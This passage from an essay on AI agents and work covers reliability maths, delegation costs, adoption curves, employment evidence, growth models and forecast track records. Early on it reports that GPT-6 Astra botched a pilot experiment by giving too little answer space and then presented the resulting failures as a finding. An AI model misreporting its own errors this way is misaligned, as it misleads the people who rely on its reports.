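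The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A manager would need to know the experiment well to notice the mistake.

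Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch AI now partly automates it. The 65% average therefore covers only work that AI can't yet do well enough, and understates how much AI helps the staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round that included newer models, and none of the six models met the employee standard.

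The test covers only a few tasks at one research organisation, judged by the people whose jobs are in question. It is still informative because it applies the rule that employers use. A half-right invoice is no use to the building firm unless somebody finds the errors.

### Reliability

Toby Ord's model of a constant failure rate per minute of human work gives a simple idea of what a stricter standard costs. If $h_{50}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

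$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h_{50}},$$

and the longest task it can finish with probability $q$ is

$$h_q = h_{50}\,\log_2(1/q).$$

The table applies this to an agent with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours. The last column uses the typical slope of METR's fitted curves instead.

| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's typical curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
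| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 56 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

Real agents fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and less often on very long ones. For a 48-hour task, this agent has a 6% chance of success under Ord's model and a 23% chance under METR's curve. Zhao showed that we can't infer the reason from the shape of the curve. The RLI results don't fit the model at all, because success there doesn't fall with task length.

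Both figures in the bottom row are extrapolations. A tester would need about 300 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, but METR's revised suite had only 228 tasks across all lengths.

Running an unreliable agent several times on the same task would help much less than if each attempt were independent. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, but agents in METR's data mostly either passed a given task on every run or failed it on every run. Employers would also need someone to identify the successful attempt.

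### When delegating a task pays

An employer doesn't need 99% reliability if checking is cheap and the failures are easy to spot. Suppose an agent tries a task, a person checks the result, and a person does the task from scratch if the agent failed. Let $a$ be the cost of the agent's time, $c$ the cost of checking, $H$ the cost of having a person do the task, and $p$ the agent's chance of success. The expected cost of delegating is $a + c + (1-p)H$, which is less than $H$ when

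$$a + c < pH.$$

If a task costs $100 when a person does it, and delegating it takes $5 of agent time and $30 of checking, delegation saves money when the agent succeeds more than 35% of the time. A cheaper agent would barely lower that threshold, because even a free one would need to succeed more than 30% of the time. Cutting the cost of checking to $10, with the agent still at $5, would lower it to 15%.

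The calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker misses a fraction $m$ of them, and each missed error costs $L$, the condition becomes

$$a + c + (1-p)\bigl[(1-m)H + mL\bigr] < H.$$

The next table uses the same costs, assuming a $30 check catches nine in ten failures. It also shows the results without a check.

| Cost of an undetected error | Success rate needed with checking | Success rate needed without checking |
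|---|---|---|
| $100 | 35% | 5% |
| $500 | 54% | 81% |
| $2,000 | 78% | 95% |
| $10,000 | 94% | 99% |

A wrong colour in an internal chart belongs near the top of the table, and a payroll error that leads to a tax penalty belongs near the bottom. On METR's typical curve, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at about 82% of two-hour tasks. If agents did as well on the building firm's tasks as on the benchmark's, that success rate would be high enough for the third row but not the fourth.

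People also make undetected errors, and a fair comparison has to include them. If the bookkeeper makes a $2,000 mistake on 2% of tasks, her work costs $140 a task once those mistakes are counted, and the agent needs a success rate of 68% instead of 78%.

Using another AI to check the work could save money, but the checker can accept work that people would reject. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. People therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted. The judge also let through at least 12% of the failures, which is close to the one in ten assumed above. Judging a 3D model properly means operating the software that made it, so an AI checker tends to be weak in the same places as the AI worker. The judge was still good at ranking models.

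The agent's own cost can also matter. If Fable 5 spent its whole $150 allowance on each RLI project and succeeded 15.8% of the time, delegation would save money only on projects worth more than about $950, even if checking the work were free. Most RLI projects are worth far less. But many runs presumably cost less than the limit, and a sensible client would delegate only the kinds of work that agents do well. At launch these included sound effects, logos and report writing.

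Patwardhan and colleagues analysed GDPval in a similar way, comparing experts who work alone with experts who oversee a model. Brand and Burnham expect overseeing models to take up more of people's time as the models improve. They think that even models with near-perfect scores on these tests would change office jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning them and checking the results.

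### The parts of jobs that resist

The Epoch AI results suggest that knowledge nobody has written down is a real obstacle for AI agents, because the models were weakest at tasks that involved judgement or picking up patterns from examples. Fable 5.1 was shown many graphics in the house style but still produced a cluttered chart, where a staff designer made a simple one. An experienced bookkeeper relies on similar unwritten knowledge, such as which supplier often bills twice and whether the owner wants to hear about late payments before anyone phones the customer.

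This obstacle may shrink, because an agent could read and remember every email the firm has ever sent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can keep searchable notes across long sessions and that it asks questions when the answer would change the result, though this is the company's account of its own product. Existing tests can't show whether the obstacle will shrink, because they give each agent a single attempt and no feedback. A new bookkeeper would also look poor if the firm judged her only on her first morning. But people gain some knowledge by doing the routine work, so if an agent enters the invoices, there may be nobody at the firm who would notice that a supplier has started billing twice.

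A more capable model doesn't automatically bear more responsibility for its work. If a business's tax return is wrong, the owner wants somebody who can explain the mistake to the tax office and who could lose a job or a licence over it. A software company could take over part of this role by guaranteeing its agent's work, and presumably would once errors were rare enough for it to price the guarantee. Until then a person has to sign, although one person might sign for work that used to occupy several.

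GDPval and RLI don't test physical work. A firm can often redesign work to eliminate a small physical task, for instance by having builders photograph their receipts, but automating an electrician's job would require capable robots. People who expect such robots soon usually argue that AI will speed up robotics research, so their forecast depends on the takeoff arguments rather than on any test of agents at work.

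RLI also excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients, such as tutoring and customer service. GDPval covers a little of this work, with tasks such as answering a written enquiry about a retirement savings plan. Agents can already write a good reply to a clear question. There is much less evidence that they can calm an angry subcontractor, or work out that a client who asks for a cheaper kitchen wants a smaller one. Some customers will also prefer a person even when the AI is just as good, and better models would not change that.

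The general argument that all these obstacles will fall is that earlier ones fell quickly. Operating ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard was a serious weakness of AI agents in 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the tests of professional work in OpenAI's launch post, against 18.1% for its predecessor. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models took six months to go from struggling with a long strategy game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the newest Anthropic models almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and says their remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors.

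AI may improve more slowly at using judgement when requests are unclear. This skill is hard to score, and Epoch AI's staff still found it lacking in models that lead the benchmarks. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho made forecasts about his own tasks in *How close is AI to taking my job?* He gave AI a 10% chance of correctly rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model on its first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

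Mollick's definition excludes work with people and physical things, and he points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. But the remaining tasks may not fill a working week. If agents did all the bookkeeping at the building firm except the judgement, signatures and phone calls that take up a fifth of the bookkeeper's time, she could do that part for five firms. An occupation could therefore lose most of its jobs even if agents never learn to do all of its tasks.

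## How fast firms adopt agents and jobs change

Even if agents can do four-fifths of a bookkeeper's work, her job changes only when her employer starts using them. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and workers diffusion, and they usually describe it with an S-shaped curve. A few firms try the technology first, many others copy them, and adoption slows when only reluctant firms are left.

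### The diffusion curve

The standard version is the logistic curve,

$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-g(t-t_0)}},$$

where $A$ is the share of firms that have adopted by time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and $g$ is the growth rate. Between 10% and 90% of the ceiling, the ratio of adopters to remaining firms goes from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, so the time this takes is

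$$\frac{\ln 81}{g} \approx \frac{4.39}{g}.$$

A growth rate of 0.44 a year means ten years.

Factory electrification took about three times as long. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David wrote that electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. That is a growth rate of about 0.15, or 30 years to go from 10% to 90%.

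The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used the electrification of factories to explain why new technologies spread slowly, in a conversation that O'Reilly published. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The machines still had to stand wherever the shafts ran, so the owners gained little. The large gains came after factories gave each machine its own small motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, and managers and workers had to learn a different way of running the factory.

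### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI now range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three estimates. The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Ramp, which handles corporate spending, counts the businesses in its data that paid for an AI product during the month. The consultancy McKinsey asks individual respondents whether their organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function.

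| Measure | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, all firms | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, 20–49 employees | October 2026 | 23.8% |
| Census Bureau, 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

McKinsey's figure is the highest partly because 36% of its respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's figure covers only businesses in its own transaction data, although the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as more than half of all businesses. Ramp's figure also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, so it could be too low for the firms it covers. The Census figure is the best guide to the typical firm, but most firms are tiny, and the typical worker's employer is larger than the typical firm.

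The figures by size come from *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), which averages the last six surveys. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of the same survey seemed to show AI use falling at large companies. The Bureau has since changed the question, and under the new wording use has risen steadily at firms of every size. The building firm has forty employees, and about a quarter of firms in its size group use AI. The St. Louis Fed reports that a firm's industry matters more than its size. Construction has one of the lowest rates of AI use among the sectors in the Ramp data.

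Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that, under the survey question's new wording, the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% eleven months later. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its growth rate is about 0.5 a year, and 90% of firms would use AI by 2033. The old question covered only AI used to produce goods and services. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share answering yes to it rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, which is also a growth rate of about 0.5 a year. Models improved greatly over those three years, but firms' adoption doesn't seem to have sped up.

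The projection to 2033 depends on the ceiling, which nobody can infer from the early part of a curve. If the ceiling is 50%, the same two points fit a curve that grows faster now and levels off around 2030.

### How much they use it

A firm counts as an AI user whether one employee asked a chatbot to rewrite an email or agents run its whole accounts department. The share of work hours in which people use AI is more relevant to jobs, but the estimates are old. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) used a range of 0.5% to 3.5% for August 2024, which oliviahelens quotes in a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026) gave their forecasters an estimate of 3.35% for 2024, and the median economist expected 10.1% in 2030. Those two figures imply a growth rate of 0.2, much closer to the rate for electric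 motors than to the rate for firms trying AI.

Assisted hours also include work that a person still does. Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies conversations with its Claude models, found that users handed over a complete task in 39% of conversations in August 2025, up from 27% about eight months earlier. These data cover one company's users and predate most of the agents in the tests above, and a complete task can be as small as translating a paragraph.

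Revenue figures are more up to date, but companies count revenue differently. News reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the true figure was $20 billion lower, because the higher one had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. According to Fortune's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence that demand has stalled. In the Ramp data, the share of businesses paying OpenAI had levelled off by the end of 2025, while Anthropic's share rose sharply in early 2026 and overtook OpenAI's.

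AI revenue of $50 billion worldwide equals about 0.4% of the more than $12 trillion that American employers pay each year in wages and salaries. If AI did the work for a tenth of what people charge, that revenue could buy work worth 4% of American wages. But much of the revenue comes from people chatting with an assistant, which doesn't replace anybody's labour.

### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" is the best-known argument that adoption will be slow. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They separate four steps: inventing new methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and reorganising to benefit from them. Different factors limit the speed of each step, and better models directly speed up only the first.

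A new model is only the first step in automating the building firm's payroll. A software company has to turn it into a product that handles unusual cases. The owner has to trust that product, which is harder when mistakes are expensive, and even a very capable model takes time to build up a safety record. The firm's accountant, its insurer and the tax office may each need new rules about who is responsible. Some of these changes need several organisations to agree and can stall for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up to the essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

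They conclude that AI couldn't remove these limits by improving its own design, since the limits are outside the AI. They also point out that OpenAI sends engineers to work at customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which would be unnecessary if firms could adopt capable models without help.

Narayanan (2026) has since said, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement makes future impacts unlike past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but still argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

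### The case for a few years

The opposing argument is that a sufficiently capable agent is more like a new employee than a new motor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called such an agent a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Weaker models need custom software and redesigned processes before they are useful. A drop-in worker would get an email address and a login, read the firm's old files and ask questions when something was unclear. Firms already know how to work with a remote bookkeeper, so they would have nothing to redesign. Aschenbrenner expected drop-in workers to arrive before firms had done much of the work of integrating weaker models. Adoption could therefore look slow for years and then jump when these workers became available.

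AI can also do part of its own installation, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign the factories that used them. An agent could map how invoices move through the office, write the code that connects the bank to the accounts, and work in parallel with the bookkeeper for three months while the owner compares the results. New companies can also change an industry even if established firms don't reorganise. If a new accounting company built around agents charges a quarter of the price, the building firm can outsource its books without reorganising.

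The drop-in argument is strongest for remote work where mistakes do little harm. A drop-in agent wouldn't shorten a licensing process, and even human hires take months to become useful. The argument also assumes an agent that doesn't exist yet, since the best models still fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's test. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that the last bit of reliability takes years of real use to develop. *Lab vs. Life*, which compares their essay with *AI 2027*, identifies this as a basic difference between the two. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a company, while in the essay each advance depends on feedback from people using the last one.

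A good test of the two views would be how quickly firms adopt agents after the agents meet an employer's standard for some occupation at an acceptable price. A record benchmark score can't settle the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep rising quickly. If thousands of ordinary firms hand over most of the work within two or three years, without restructuring, the drop-in view is right about that occupation. If they take ten years, or if only the firms that reorganise benefit, the comparison with electricity is accurate. The growth rate of adoption would show the difference early. It has stayed near 0.5 so far, which is consistent with both views because no agent has yet met the standard for a whole job.

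### Jobs so far

The clearest sign of an effect on employment comes from young workers in the United States. Karger and colleagues report that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to compare occupations with different exposure to AI. The study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to others after generative AI became widespread, while older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which would make sense if firms were keeping experienced workers and hiring fewer beginners.

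Timing alone can't show that AI was the cause. Exposed occupations include many software jobs, and technology companies also cut back after 2022 for other reasons, including higher interest rates. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) tested the explanation more directly in Denmark, where official registers link workers to their employers. They found a similar decline among young workers, but it wasn't related to whether the employer had adopted generative AI.

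That seriously weakens the simplest explanation, in which a firm adopts AI and stops hiring juniors. AI could still affect hiring in other ways. A firm may hire less because it expects to use AI next year, or because it is losing work to a competitor that already does. A firm that adopts AI may also win customers and hire more, which would hide the losses at other firms.

AI's effects on jobs are hard to see across the whole economy. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations, grouped by exposure to AI, was broadly stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, though wages there had not fallen.

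Firms themselves report almost nothing. The Census Bureau has twice asked how AI affected a business's total employment over the previous six months.

| Answer | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar across firm sizes, and that the information sector was the only one where fewer than 92% of firms reported no change. The survey counts firms rather than jobs, so a company that cuts 5,000 jobs counts the same as one that adds a single person. Some managers may also not think of leaving a job unadvertised as an effect of AI. Still, the share of firms reporting a decrease fell, when it should have risen if agents had already been replacing workers on a large scale. The answers predate this year's strongest agents, so they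 can't rule out a change since February.

### Explosive growth and weak links

The largest forecasts of AI's economic effect come from models in which AI replaces labour entirely. Normally, an economy that keeps building machines runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If AI can operate the machines, the economy can build workers too, and doubling both doubles output. If AI also does the research, growth speeds up, and some versions of the model reach infinite output on a finite date, as the feedback equation for software does.

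Erdil and Besiroglu (2024, cited in Karger et al.) gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. By contrast, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that realistic near-term adoption would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He reasoned that most tasks AI could then help with were low in value or could not be automated reliably.

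Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, accept the feedback loop but apply the bottleneck argument to the whole economy. In their model, tasks are "weak links" that can't easily stand in for one another. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how well one task can replace another, and tasks are weak links when it is below 1. If a set of tasks that takes a share $s$ of spending suddenly becomes free and unlimited, output rises by at most a factor of

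$$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, this is $1/(1-s)$. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise total output by only about 2%. Unlimited output from half of all tasks would double total output, and unlimited output from 90% would raise it tenfold.

These limits assume that displaced workers don't move to other tasks. In a simple version of the model, where labour does every task at first, moving all of them to the remaining tasks would raise the twofold limit to fourfold and the tenfold limit to a hundredfold. Weak links therefore still allow enormous growth but delay most of it until nearly everything is automated, as Jones (2026) also concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

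Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data since 1950. They used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They estimate that productivity growth in private business would have been 87% lower if no more tasks had been automated after 1950.

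They then project the model forwards under two assumptions. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth accelerates for decades but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only when the last weak links are automated. The numbers are preliminary and depend heavily on the assumed pace of automation.

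Critics mostly dispute that pace. The *weak links* argument may be right, but the bottlenecks could still disappear soon if AI learns the remaining tasks quickly. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), an investor replying to Jones expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because the investor thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Some economists have also built models in which growth explodes despite the bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues, in which a singularity remains possible if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

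Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links, the tasks that hold output back. Partial automation has historically produced modest growth, which supports Jones and Tonetti's mechanism. The history is weaker evidence for their dates, because no earlier technology could learn whatever task was holding output back.

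### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, asked for economic forecasts with AI's capabilities held fixed. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Most of the 4,866 experts they contacted declined, and they reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match the people invited.

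Participants forecast the economy they expected, and then the economy under slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, like those in LEAP's first wave. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of every paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Participants also knew that regulation or social norms might delay its use.

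| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity, 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% |

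(All rows after the first are medians.)

For the late 2040s, the median economist expected GDP growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. In the rapid scenario, the median superforecaster expected 4.0% and the median AI expert 5.3%. All of these medians are far below the 30% that some models of explosive growth produce.

Unemployment barely moves because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, does fall when they stop looking. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. The gap between the two scenarios is about 10 million people, which estimates AI's effect only if the scenarios are otherwise alike.

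In the last row of the table, the median economist expects that twenty years after machines overtake people at most tasks, at no greater cost, people will still do 38% of their working hours without generative AI. In their written reasons, the economists most often cited slow diffusion, which they frequently compared to electrification. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

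Those are sensible reasons for growth to stay ordinary until 2030, especially because the first GDP forecast is an average over five years, most of which would pass before the capabilities existed. They are weaker reasons for 2050. If firms adopted a fully capable AI at a growth rate of 0.44, adoption would go from 10% to 90% in about ten years, half the time between 2030 and 2050. An economist who forecasts 3.5% growth in the late 2040s has to expect diffusion closer to the pace of electric motors, weak links that last for decades, or a rapid scenario less extreme than its description. Karger and colleagues suspect that the historical charts in the survey may have anchored people to past growth.

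A later survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, in June and July 2026, had somewhat higher numbers. Advanced economies as a group have grown by about 2% a year. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected them to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

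### How much disagreement is about economics

Karger and colleagues found that the economists they surveyed disagreed about growth more because of the economics than because of how good they expected AI to be. Cunningham (2025) had argued the opposite, writing that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." When all the surveyed economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts for growth in 2025–2029 still ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. That 1.6-point spread is larger than the 1.3-point difference between the median forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

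The researchers also split the total variance of the forecasts to separate each economist's own uncertainty from differences between economists. For each economist, they fitted one probability distribution to the overall forecast and another to the forecast for rapid progress, then derived the mean and variance for the other two scenarios combined.

| Share of total variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
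|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Disagreement connected with the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty | 83.6% | 60.2% |

On these figures, economists disagree almost as much when capability is held fixed. But the method probably exaggerates how much of their disagreement is about economics. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those is coming as disagreement about economics. The scenarios also fix capability only in 2030. One economist may imagine AI that stops improving then and another may imagine superintelligence by 2040, and the method would count their different forecasts for 2050 as a disagreement about economics.

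Some of the disagreement is economic, since the written reasons include many arguments about adoption, institutions and new jobs. The forecasters were also very unsure of their answers. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined distribution gave about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050.

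## How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can check the economists' forecasts for 2050 yet, but many earlier forecasts about AI can now be checked. Over the past two years, AI's abilities improved faster than most forecasters expected, while several famous predictions about AI replacing workers set dates that were much too early. Both patterns are based on a small number of overlapping questions, so they are limited evidence about when AGI will arrive.

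### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast needs a date, a threshold and a probability to be scored properly. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 ends with nine forecasts for the next twelve months, and the last is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it comes without a definition. The forecast was already true when Benaich made it by the standard of the *Nature* piece that counted current models as AGI, but AGI might still not exist in 2050 by the standard of the LEAP panel.

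A forecast can be hard to score even when its threshold looks precise. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's earlier prediction about AI writing a paper from scratch that was fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By mid-2026, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. *Hurtling through 2026* calls the result ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit".

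The probability is the part that forecasters most often leave out. On its predictions page, the State of AI Report grades 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%. That would be superb for a list of long shots and poor for a list of near-certainties. With a stated probability $p$, a common way to score a forecast is

$$(p-o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so overconfidence is expensive. Saying 50% every time guarantees 0.25.

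### Capability came sooner than most people expected

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with the expectations of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, but Todd thinks their error was small because what they expected within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

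| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | August 2025 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test: 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | August 2025 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026: 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
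| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics: about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | December 2024 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

The question in the last row gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples, and Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey. If the researchers' uncertainty had the same shape as the typical curve for HLMI, their median wait of 30 years would have implied only about a 1% chance of a solution in the first 21 months. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, which scores 0.86 on the formula above if the solution holds up. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such a result, and the cognitive scientist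 Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as fantasy.

The time horizon forecasts show how a sensible method can go wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Reaching 3.5 hours by the end of the year would take 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. That matches the trend since 2019, which is much slower than the trend since 2024. If the rough conversion from a 50% horizon of one work week holds, METR's November result implies that models have already reached the eight-hour 80% horizon that experts expected by 2030 and the public by 2037.

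Todd made a similar mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark can take about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so a score can rise slowly at first and then quickly. A rule that multiplies the *odds* of a correct answer by a constant factor each year reflects this pattern. FrontierMath scores went from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% a year later. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the forecast for September 2026 is 91%, close to the actual 94%, while a straight line in percentage points gives 70%.

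The rule isn't as good as that suggests. OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score to 24% within weeks, and the same calculation from there gives only 55%. A forecaster still had to decide whether o3 was a lucky jump or part of the trend.

Some forecasters did not underestimate AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, which explains AI trends to the public. Most were fairly junior, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

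| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |

Two of those medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. On FrontierMath, these forecasters did far better than Todd, who months later expected a lower score for the end of the following year. Their Cybench forecast was wrong partly because many of the forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might alarm people.

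Todd's favorable verdict on company leaders doesn't fit all of them. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he forecast that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares the two forecasts, which both gave the end of the following year as the date.

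Anthropic made a more serious forecast that is nearly due. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this forecast specific enough to score and explains why its author doubts it. If Todd's rule of thumb for six-month promises also held for this 22-month forecast, such AI would arrive between early 2027 and autumn 2030. Todd offers no evidence that the rule applies to periods that long.

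### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because Kokotajlo and colleagues filled it with dates and quantities. It tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose agents automate first coding and then AI research. Superintelligence follows during 2027, while a Chinese rival called DeepCent tries to keep up. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down.

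Kokotajlo had some reason to trust the approach. Astral Codex Ten describes his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed, though the blog's writer later co-wrote *AI 2027* and so isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo has since conceded that AI propaganda was less effective than he had feared.

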